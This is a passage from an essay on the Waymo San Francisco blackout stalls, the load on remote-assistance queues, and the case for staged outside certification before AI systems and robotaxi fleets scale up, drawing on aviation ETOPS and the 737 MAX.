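Two published counts of the stalled cars are too high because they count stops as cars. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times article in the Star, reports that nearly 1,600 Waymos froze for at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about 1.9 per car. At most 829 different cars therefore stopped, but Waymo has not published the exact number.

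Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo knew of two cases where first responders moved a car, but the city documented at least four.

### A rule from a smaller fleet

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and was now refining it to match its current scale. The rule had worked in earlier, smaller outages, as the company's lawyer told the commission in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Those successes were no evidence of how the rule would work with a larger fleet in a larger outage.

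Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At the hearing, Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

Koopman, who had earlier reconstructed the Cruise collision, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems. The timeline largely supports him. Waymo kept accepting passengers for almost an hour after the surge began, and for more than three hours after firefighters had moved the car at the substation. But stopping new trips would still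 have left hundreds of cars on the road, and the rule that made them wait was a design decision.

### The queue

A simple formula shows when a remote assistance desk becomes overloaded:

load = V × r × m ÷ (60 × c),

where V is the number of vehicles, r the requests per vehicle per hour, m the minutes an assistant spends on each request, and c the number of assistants on duty. When the load is below 1, the desk keeps up on average. When it is above 1, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them.

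Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives two of these numbers for February 2026: about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide. The company has not disclosed its request rate, so the rates below are invented. The half-minute per request is also invented, although Waymo's letter to Senator Markey (2026) says an exchange typically lasts only seconds.

| Requests per car per hour (invented) | Load | Growth of the backlog |
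|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | None |
| 2 | 0.71 | None |
| 2.8 | 1.00 | No spare capacity |
| 4 | 1.43 | 3,600 requests per hour |
| 8 | 2.86 | 15,600 requests per hour |

If each request takes half a minute, 70 assistants can answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. Above that rate, the queue in this model grows without limit. A real queue cannot be longer than the fleet, because a waiting car does not usually send another request. If cars sent four requests per hour of driving, about 900 of the 3,000 would eventually be standing still at any moment, and each request would stop a car for more than six minutes.

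The model leaves out some things that help Waymo and some that hurt it. Waymo says in its letter that cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, so the assistants' workload may grow more slowly than the fleet. But the 70 assistants are not interchangeable, because they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and each can take only the types of request that Waymo has certified them for.

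The published totals also suggest that a lack of assistants was not the whole problem. If each of 7,000 crossings had taken half a minute of an assistant's time, 70 people could have handled them all in 50 minutes. The backlog must therefore have come from a sharp peak, repeated requests, slow answers, or having far fewer than 70 people available for this kind of question.

Some evidence suggests that answers were slow. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. City AM's *Waymo's Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch* quotes a company statement that the effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The same outage therefore raised r in the formula, and probably m too.

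### Independent requests and common events

Whether a larger operation copes better depends on why the cars ask for help. If one car meets a fallen branch and another a badly parked van, their requests are independent, and a large help desk has an advantage because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. It loses that advantage when all the cars ask because of the same blackout. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for many units failing together because they share a flaw, a dependency or a triggering event.

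The table uses a standard queueing formula to compare a small company with a larger one. Each car makes 2.24 independent requests per hour, and each request takes half a minute on average. The last two rows show what happens if every car makes a request at once.

| | 300 cars, 7 assistants | 3,000 cars, 70 assistants | 3,000 cars, 59 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent requests that have to wait | 49% | 5% | 60% |
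| Average wait | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Cars that stop in a common event | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Time to answer them all | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |

The efficiency that comes with size on ordinary days encourages managers to cut staff they would need when one event stops many cars at once. The larger company's desk is normally about a hundred times faster than the small company's, although both have the same number of cars per assistant. Its manager could reasonably decide to cut the desk from 70 people to 59, since the average wait would still be shorter than at the small company. But in such an event, the larger company has ten times as many cars standing in the road, and the cut adds four minutes to the time it takes to clear them.

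The gap could be far larger for a whole country. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses queueing theory to discuss how many remote drivers the United States would need if all its vehicles drove themselves. It compares 19,072 remote drivers with 147,000 simultaneous requests for help in an emergency, almost eight per driver.

A system can meet a target for average reliability and still fail for hours at a time. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) looks for the smallest number of supervisors that achieves a chosen level of long-term reliability. Suppose that level is 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% of a year is about nine hours, which could be spread across many failures of a few seconds each or fall in a single evening. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) addresses this more directly by modelling requests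 that arrive in large batches and calculating the probability that they exceed the supervisors' capacity.

A larger fleet helps when an event is local and the remote assistance desk serves several cities. During a power outage in San Francisco, for example, assistants who would otherwise be helping cars in Phoenix can take some of the load. The dangerous events are those that affect a large share of the fleet, or the desk itself.

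Something like this seems to have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in roads across the city. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports a police officer's estimate that at least 100 cars stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and his calls to customer service went unanswered.

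Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system, and that a driving software fault was less likely. If he is right, the failure that stopped the cars also cut them off from the people who could have helped, and having more of those people would have made no difference.

### Road space, batteries and tow trucks

A car that stops in its lane also takes up shared road space. One car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can steer around it. A San Francisco resident told Fortune that he saw five stopped at the junction outside his flat during the city's blackout.

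Stopped cars can also prevent each other from recovering. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the local firefighters' union says that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first cannot determine how to proceed, the rest get stuck behind it. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as independent. If an assistant answers the fifth car in a line before the first, the fifth still cannot move. Smith also warns that handling the queue poorly can make delays grow well beyond what the shortage of assistants alone would cause.

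A company can prepare for a large event and still lack a way to clear its stalled cars quickly, as happened to Waymo at San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre, restricted where passengers could order its cars, and provided a team to drive stuck cars by hand. More than 100,000 people came, and cars stalled in the crowds over two hours before the show began. Several ran out of battery, tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours, The Star reports.

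More remote assistants would not have recharged those batteries or opened a path for the tow trucks. Whichever resource runs out first limits an operator's capacity to recover from an event that affects many vehicles at once.

First responders are another shared resource. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that many failed automated vehicles have needed them to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls, 58% more than its daily average, so firefighters had less time to move the cars that the blackout had stranded.

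### Doctors, approvers and shared models

The same thing can happen outside traffic. Suppose a classifier reads scans for 20 hospitals, each of which produces 500 a day, and refers the uncertain ones to a team of doctors. It normally refers 5%, or 500 a day, and the team can read 700. Then the manufacturer updates the scanners' software, the images look slightly different, and the classifier refers 30%, or 3,000 a day.

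The backlog grows by 2,300 scans in one day. Even if the manufacturer reverses the update overnight, the doctors need almost 12 days to catch up, because they can read only 200 more scans a day than normally arrive. A patient whose scan had nothing to do with the update may wait just as long.

People who approve the actions of software agents may hide an overload instead of letting a queue form. An approver who receives 30 requests an hour can spend two minutes on each. If a bank changes its payment page and every agent in the company asks what to do, the same approver may receive 300 an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. A robotaxi that gets no answer visibly stays where it is, but an approver under pressure can clear the whole queue by clicking "yes", and the company's figures will show fast responses and no backlog.

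Many firms may also depend on one model. Suppose 50 banks use one supplier's model to detect fraud, and each has a contract with the same agency to provide 40 reviewers if the model fails. Each bank's plan looks sound by itself. But if the supplier releases a faulty version, the banks will ask for 2,000 reviewers at once from an agency that employs 200 people.

A fallback that works for one bank may fail when many banks need it at once. This can happen with a technical fallback, such as a second model that every bank plans to switch to. Its provider may have enough computers for one new customer but not for 50. A certifier who examines one bank at a time would not find this problem, so someone has to add up the demand for each shared fallback across all the firms that rely on it.

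### What a certificate has to specify

A certificate of safe-fail behaviour therefore needs to state the largest number of units it covers. For robotaxis, it needs to state both the fleet size and the number of vehicles that one event could affect. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). By August 2026, it had nearly 4,000. With 4,000 vehicles and the same 70 assistants, the limit in the queue model falls from 2.8 to 2.1 requests per car per hour. SFMTA has asked the state to scale its emergency planning requirements with fleet size and service area.

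The certificate must also state the capacity of the fallback during the event. Assistants count only if Waymo has certified them for the task and they can still reach the cars. The number needed to answer N simultaneous requests within T minutes is roughly

c = N × m ÷ T.

If all 829 cars had sent requests at once, and each request took half a minute to handle, Waymo would have needed about 207 assistants to handle them all within two minutes. If better software had meant that only one car in ten sent a request, it would have needed 21. Reducing requests by marking a region as blacked out may therefore achieve more than hiring assistants.

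But it also removes a check. A car that no longer requests confirmation will not block the junction, but if it misjudges the crossing, nobody will correct it. The 7,000 successful crossings are limited evidence that this is safe, because Waymo's total does not separate crossings an assistant confirmed from those the cars made alone. A certifier should ask for that breakdown before accepting the new rule.

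The certificate must specify the worst common event it covers. "Power failure" is too vague, because Waymo's cars had coped with smaller outages. A useful description would give the share of the city without power, the state of the mobile network, the time of day and the length of the outage. Koopman told Insurance Journal that, after this blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

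No list of events will be complete, so the operator also needs a way to reduce demand when the fallback is close to its limit. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in a letter to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026 and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

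A safe state gives better protection if it does not depend on an assistant's answer. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. A truck that has pulled off can wait in a long queue for assistance without endangering anyone, provided the shoulder has room for every truck that needs it.

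A complete claim for a robotaxi service might read as follows, using invented figures. The operator will run at most 800 cars in the city, and the claim lapses if the fleet exceeds that number. If a third of the city loses power for six hours on a Saturday evening and half the mobile network fails, no more than ten cars will stand in a traffic lane for longer than two minutes, and none will block an emergency vehicle for longer than one minute. The operator will have 60 assistants trained to handle dark traffic signals and 15 tow trucks available within ten minutes, none of which it has promised to another city. If more than 30 cars are waiting for an assistant's answer, the operator will stop accepting passengers and start taking cars off the road.

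## The argument for certifying before increasing throughput

A limit of 800 cars, like the one in the last example, helps only if someone has to check the claim again before the operator runs more. The case for requiring that check is an argument with this conclusion:

Before an operator greatly increases a system's throughput, someone outside the operator's team should confirm that, at the new throughput, the system fails safely and outsiders can audit it.

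Throughput is the number of decisions, trips or actions that all copies of the system carry out per unit of time. A "large" step has no exact cutoff, but a tenfold rise is clearly one, and so is a smaller rise that puts more load on the reviewers or the fallback than has been tested. "At the new level" means that the evidence must come from the higher throughput, so a successful drill with 300 cars does not count for 3,000. The conclusion does not require the system to make fewer errors than before.

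Six premises support it:

1. Harm accumulates until someone notices an error and fixes it.
2. Auditability comes first, because claims about accuracy and incidents rest on the records.
3. Fallback capacity does not grow by itself.
4. Growth is hard to reverse.
5. Operators can gather the evidence at lower throughput.
6. Waiting costs less than it saves.

The first four premises are separate reasons for caution, so the argument could still hold if one of them were false. It needs both of the last two, because a check that is impossible or too expensive is useless however dangerous growth may be.

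### Bad decisions before anyone notices

Suppose a system gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, and reviewers check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day. On average, they will take 100 days to find a wrong one. By then, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will have made about 100 wrong decisions, and one that makes a million a day will have made about 10,000.

The general formula is

B = N ÷ c,

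where B is the average number of bad decisions up to the first one that reviewers catch, N is the number of decisions per day, and c is the number of checks per day. The error rate cancels out. If developers make the system ten times more accurate, it makes a tenth as many bad decisions a day, but the reviewers take ten times as long to find one. These are averages, and luck matters a good deal. One time in twenty, the count would pass about 300 in the smaller system and 30,000 in the larger one.

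But N ÷ c depends only on the share of decisions that reviewers check. If the operator keeps checking 1%, the larger system gets 10,000 checks a day, and reviewers find the first error after about a day instead of 100 days. The number of bad decisions made by then stays near 100. For noticing errors, the premise therefore holds only where audit capacity grows more slowly than throughput.

Checking will probably lag behind throughput unless someone insists that it keep up. At five minutes per check, one person can do about 100 checks a day, but 10,000 would take more than 100 people. A manager may see no reason to hire them, because a random sample of 100 a day measures the error rate about as precisely for a million decisions as for 10,000. If the error rate stayed the same, the weekly quality report would not change, even though there would be about a hundred times as many undiscovered victims.

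Complaints can reveal some of the errors that reviewers would otherwise have to find, and their number grows with throughput at no cost to the operator. A passenger dropped at the wrong address by a robotaxi will probably report it, but a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's model may never suspect an error. The premise is therefore strongest for failures that the people affected don't notice.

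Fixing an error also takes time, and keeping the share of reviews constant does not shorten it. The table assumes that the error rate stays the same and that a repair takes five days.

| Decisions per day | Checks per day | Days to find an error | Bad decisions by then | Bad decisions during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 500 |
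| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 500 |

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is an example of a slow repair. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the company recalled more than 3,800 cars in June, after its cars had driven into freeway work zones at least 13 times. According to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, Waymo suspended freeway rides while it updated the software, then gradually restored them.

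*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight similar incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo released another update. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the November recall at 4,488 cars, roughly 15% more than in June.

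Waymo had noticed the problem and taken its cars off freeways during the first repair, yet the same kind of fault returned in a larger fleet. A certifier who had to confirm the repair before freeway rides resumed might have found what was still wrong. But closed lanes differ so much from site to site that a test could also have missed it.

### Records before results

Outsiders can learn a lot about a system without the operator's records, by using police crash reports, insurance claims and hospital records. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. If outsiders can measure safety this way, it is less obvious that a system has to be auditable before its use is scaled up.

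The same study shows the limits of outside evidence. Its data included incidents from several operators, but the comparison covered only Waymo, because Waymo publishes its mileage. Without the miles driven, outsiders can't turn another company's reported crashes into a crash rate.

Crash data also omit most failures that end harmlessly. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, counts blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Companies may record such events differently. The Next Web reports that Tesla's safety monitors sometimes take the wheel when a car cannot merge back into traffic, and that these interventions do not fall under the same reporting framework as Waymo's driverless service. Comparing the two companies' incident totals could easily mislead an outsider.

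Some evidence does not depend on the operator's records. For example, a certifier can inject 299 errors and record how the system responds. The tests of safe-fail behaviour and of auditability can therefore run at the same time. The records only have to be in order before anyone uses operating experience as evidence. The operator cannot later recover inputs it did not record, although it can repeat a failed test.

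### Who pays for the fallback

An operator can copy software almost for free, but it has to hire and train remote assistants, and a hospital may wait years for another radiologist. The human fallback therefore does not grow with throughput unless someone plans and pays for it.

A company would reply that it has a strong incentive to do so, since stranded customers are bad for business. Better software can also reduce the need. If throughput rises tenfold while requests for help per trip fall by 90%, the existing team can still handle an ordinary day.

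That reply does not cover common-cause failures such as the San Francisco blackout. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that such failures could invalidate safety forecasts that treat crashes as independent.

The business incentive is also weak where the harm falls on other people. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, some people, not necessarily Waymo customers, were stuck behind the company's cars for more than three hours. Four days later, the head of the US vehicle safety regulator wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The Next Web reports that the regulator demanded a remedy by the end of July and that the problems continued after the deadline.

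This is the best-supported of the six premises, partly because it is so limited. An operator may well have enough capacity for the next step, and the premise implies only that someone should check. That check should include the firefighters, tow trucks and road space that the operator does not own.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the difficulty of reversing growth in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge's dilemma is that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

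In 1975, Jones and colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis observed that success with safe designs leads engineers to build ever larger systems, which rarely fail but do enormous damage when they do. Trial and error, the usual way of improving a technology, then becomes "increasingly dangerous". They wrote that nobody could propose a trial nuclear power plant in the expectation that its failure would supply the missing knowledge.

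A workshop at the institute that July discussed how people lose the ability to turn back. *Hypotheticality, Resilience and Option Foreclosure* (Clark and Swain, 1975), the notes from that workshop, describes a sequence of decisions in which managers can either retreat or pay for a correction. They tend to choose the correction as long as it is only moderately expensive, and each correction leaves them fewer options. If a robotaxi company responds to every problem by adding depots and expanding its help desk, each expansion increases what it would lose by shrinking the fleet.

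One aim in the notes was to make systems "safe for trial and error", and safe-fail behaviour serves that aim. If each failed trial does only limited harm, an operator can keep learning from failures at a throughput that would otherwise be intolerable.

There is a serious historical objection to the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that societies often manage to control a technology after it is in wide use. Countries allowed millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. They could do so because the harm came through familiar chemistry, even when the engines were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power had less predictable failures, but their engineers built in several layers of protection, and a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

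The aviation example favours certification, since precaution was part of the system as it grew. The car example applies only where the damage is gradual and reversible enough for a late response to work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists kinds of risk that societies have managed less well, including those that depend on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from broad, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose software agents fit both descriptions better than robotaxis do.

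Regulators can still reverse some robotaxi growth quickly. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles did so on 17 November. The state could remove a few thousand cars from its freeways without stranding the public because travellers had other ways to get around.

The ability to withdraw an AI system depends on whether the old way of doing the job still exists. Suppose a classifier reads 10% of a region's scans and doctors read the rest. If the hospitals withdraw it, the doctors have 11% more scans to read. If it reads 90%, they have ten times as many, and some of the doctors may have left years ago. A certifier should ask how long it would take to return to the previous throughput and who would do the work.

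### Failures that appear only at scale

Koopman told Business Insider, in remarks that The Next Web repeats, that a company with a hundred cars can no longer ignore events that were once too rare to matter. An event that happens once in a million trips occurs on average every 1,000 days at 1,000 trips a day, but every ten days at 100,000 trips a day. If a certifier insisted on seeing every rare failure before allowing growth, no operator could grow.

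The answer is to make each step no larger than the evidence supports. By the rule for clean trials, n trips without a failure support a claimed failure rate of about 3 ÷ n. Suppose the next stage will contain k times as many trips. At that limit, the expected number of failures in the stage is 3k. If no failure can do more harm than C, the expected harm is at most 3kC. A certifier who is willing to accept expected harm of H in the next stage can therefore allow

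k = H ÷ (3C).

How fast a robotaxi service can grow depends on its safe-fail bound. Suppose a failed car blocks a traffic lane for at most ten minutes, and the city will accept 300 minutes of blocked lanes in the next stage. Then k is 10, and the company may run ten times as many trips as it has just completed. If a failed car could block the lane for 100 minutes, k would be 1, and the next stage could be no larger than the last.

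The formula assumes that the next stage resembles the last one. Koopman warns that new equipment, software updates and expansion into new areas can make past data a worse guide to the future.

Crowding is harder to deal with. Ten cars scattered across a city could complete any number of trips without showing what happens when fifty meet at one junction. Testers can reproduce some of this by sending a whole small fleet into one district, reducing the help desk in proportion, and simulating a flood of requests. They can't do much about outcomes that nobody has thought to specify, which Clark's notes for the 1975 workshop call "surprise". For those, the operator has to rely on a general limit on harm and on records good enough to explain what happened.

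Therefore, only a weaker version of the premise is true. Operators can gather enough evidence at lower throughput to justify the next increase, but seldom enough to justify the final level.

### What waiting costs

The most influential case against delay is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. It compares allowing automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

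The underlying model estimates annual road deaths with and without automated cars. Its users set inputs such as how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. In one example, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the number saved falls to 580,000.

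In every scenario in *The Enemy of Good*, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term than waiting. Waiting would do about as well only if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which the paper calls implausible.

The direct benefit of the first automated cars is small. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated cars did 5% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. If they did half the driving and were 90% safer, they would save over 16,000. Most of the benefit of early release comes from reaching that higher level of use and safety sooner, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the assumption that the cars improve faster when more people use them.

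It also depends on knowing that the cars are safer. In the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that safety is one of the inputs users specify, so no one can use the model to find out whether a real car is 10% safer. If the cars in the example were 10% more dangerous instead, they would cause 185 additional deaths each year rather than prevent 185.

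Such a small difference is very difficult to measure. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra also co-wrote, a fleet that was truly 10% safer would need to drive about 22 billion miles for an even chance of proving that its death rate was below human drivers'. RAND acknowledges in its own article that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a safety threshold.

Koopman and Widen add that the comparison can mislead even with plenty of data. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fleet that stays on safe roads looks better than it is. They also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose a company's cars have 10% fewer deaths per mile than average, but also have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver could still be worse than a person driving the same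 car, because the braking could account for the lower death rate.

*The Enemy of Good* is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from self-driving cars, but not against checking their safety. A rule that admits cars that are 10% safer than human drivers needs trustworthy records even more than a stricter rule does, because a small measurement error could let in a car that is less safe than a human driver.

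The evidence for robotaxis has improved since 2017, which strengthens the case against delay. If Waymo's 68% reduction in crashes applied equally to deaths, each mile of robotaxi driving delayed would mean almost seven times as many avoidable deaths as in RAND's 10% case. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of the current form of the argument, that regulations hindering deployment are in effect killing people. Autonomous Vehicle International also cautions that Waymo's routes do not represent all driving conditions and that the data on night driving are ambiguous.

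A rough calculation shows how many deaths a certification delay might allow. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to grow from 5 million to 50 million miles a month, and certification delays it by three months. Its cars then drive 135 million fewer miles. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles, so people driving the same distance would be involved in crashes that cause about 1.8 deaths. If robotaxis would prevent 68% of those deaths, the delay leads to about 1.2 more deaths.

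In RAND's example, by contrast, a 20-year delay leads to 520,000 additional deaths, or an average of 6,500 for every three months. The average is crude, but the gap is mostly real, because RAND's delay pushes back the whole future of the technology, while the three-month delay affects one step by one fleet.

A check that has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would have killed 40 people saves two lives on average. It is worth doing if the delay would lose 1.2 lives, but not if it would lose 6,500. The sixth premise therefore holds for short checks that run while the company is building cars and training staff, but fails for a long halt to the whole industry. It could also fail for repeated short checks if each one delays everything after it.

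Adding up lives also leaves out who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen point out that early deployment may expose today's road users to more danger for the benefit of later ones, which they consider ethically controversial. Kalra did not favour the earliest possible release either. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and thought the right answer was probably "somewhere in between".

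### Where the argument is weak

The argument is weak where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Suppose an email program puts messages in the wrong folder, and a user can correct each mistake in five seconds. If it made 10,000 mistakes before anyone noticed, as in the earlier example, users would spend about 14 hours in total correcting them. An outside audit would take more work than that. The operator should still check that the mistakes are easy to see, since a job offer hidden in the wrong folder may do someone far more harm than five seconds of lost time.

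Certification can also become a formality. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that technology assessments and environmental impact assessments rarely achieved their original aim of guiding decisions in advance. Many addressed easier questions or became largely procedural. The same could happen to certification if certifiers depend on operators for repeat business, or if they check that a fallback plan exists without testing it under overload. An empty certificate may be worse than none, because a city might rely on it to accept a large fleet that it would otherwise have treated with caution. One warning sign would be a certifier that has never refused or reduced a proposed expansion.

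The hardest problem for a single company that waits for certification is that its rivals may not. The Next Web describes Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all expanding in the summer of 2026. If only one of them stopped for certification, passengers could switch to the others, and the amount of uncertified driving might not fall. More of that driving could even shift to the company with the least informative records.

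The argument is therefore much stronger as a case for a common rule than as advice to one operator. Companies have some reason to want such a rule, since the backlash that Kalra feared would hurt careful operators as well as careless ones. But a company that is ahead may prefer to keep its lead, and a national rule does not apply to competitors abroad.

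## Approval in stages: what regulators and developers do now

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

Since 1985, aviation regulators have extended in stages how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. If one engine stops, the crew flies to the nearest suitable airport on the other, so the farther away that airport is, the longer the aircraft depends on a single engine. In 1953, when airliners still had piston engines, US regulators kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. Jet engines proved much more reliable. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985, which opened up most North Atlantic routes, and 180 minutes in 1988. Airlines call the scheme ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards.

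The FAA's advisory circular *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1988) described the evidence needed about both the aircraft and the airline. For the aircraft, the main evidence was the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across all airlines flying the same combination of airframe and engine, normally after at least 250,000 engine hours. The airline needed about a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and about a year of 120-minute operations before it could fly up to 180 minutes away. It also had to satisfy the FAA about its maintenance and crew training. Fire suppression in the cargo hold had to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

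The permitted shutdown rate fell as the distance grew. If λ is the rate per engine hour and T the diversion time in hours, the chance per flight hour of losing both engines is about

2λ²T,

because either engine can stop first, and the other must then stop within T hours.

| Diversion time | Permitted shutdown rate | Chance per flight hour of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine hours | 1 in 100 million |
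| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine hours | 1 in 417 million |

These figures are calculated as if the aircraft were at its maximum distance from a diversion airport for every hour of the flight, so the real risk is lower. The calculated risk fell by about three-quarters even though airlines got 50% more diversion time.

Nobody could have shown this by waiting for double failures. By the rule for clean trials, a claim of one in 417 million would need about 1.25 billion flight hours without a double failure. Single shutdowns are common enough to count. Thirty twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 240,000 engine hours, and at the highest shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval, they would have about five shutdowns a year. Engines run much the same over Kansas as over the Atlantic, so airlines could collect most of the evidence on routes where a shutdown did little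 harm. Robotaxi companies have this advantage for a single car's mistakes, but not for what happens when hundreds of cars stop together.

Multiplying the engines' failure probabilities works only if the engines fail independently. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost their oil on a flight from Miami to Nassau because mechanics had left the same small seals off all three. The crew restarted one engine and landed. ETOPS rules therefore discourage airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines before a flight.

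Regulators can also reduce an approval after granting it. Under the FAA's current rules, an airline that flies 180-minute routes must look for shared causes if its engine shutdown rate over twelve months exceeds 0.03 per 1,000 engine hours. A small airline can exceed that limit by chance. With ten aircraft and 80,000 engine hours a year, three shutdowns would be enough, and an airline whose true rate was 0.02 would have three or more in about 22% of years. It therefore makes sense that the first consequence is an investigation and not the loss of approval.

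A newly discovered fault can have a faster effect. In April 2018 the FAA cut the diversion time limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. Compressor blades could crack when an engine ran for a long time at high thrust, as the remaining engine must during a diversion. The failure of one engine therefore made the failure of the other more likely, so the formula no longer held. Regulators could act without grounding the aircraft because airlines could still fly it on routes closer to land.

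Regulators have also accepted good test evidence in place of experience in service. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport before it had carried paying passengers, after a test programme that included 1,000 flights imitating airline service. European regulators were less convinced and initially allowed only 120 minutes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

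The FAA also certified the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. It had approved MCAS, the plane's automatic nose-down function, which a single faulty sensor could trigger. How that happened is a troubling question for anyone who proposes certification.

The FAA has too few engineers to examine everything in a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing. The panel criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate, but it did not object to delegation itself.

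Part of the reason is that MCAS changed during development. Boeing first intended it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about this change.

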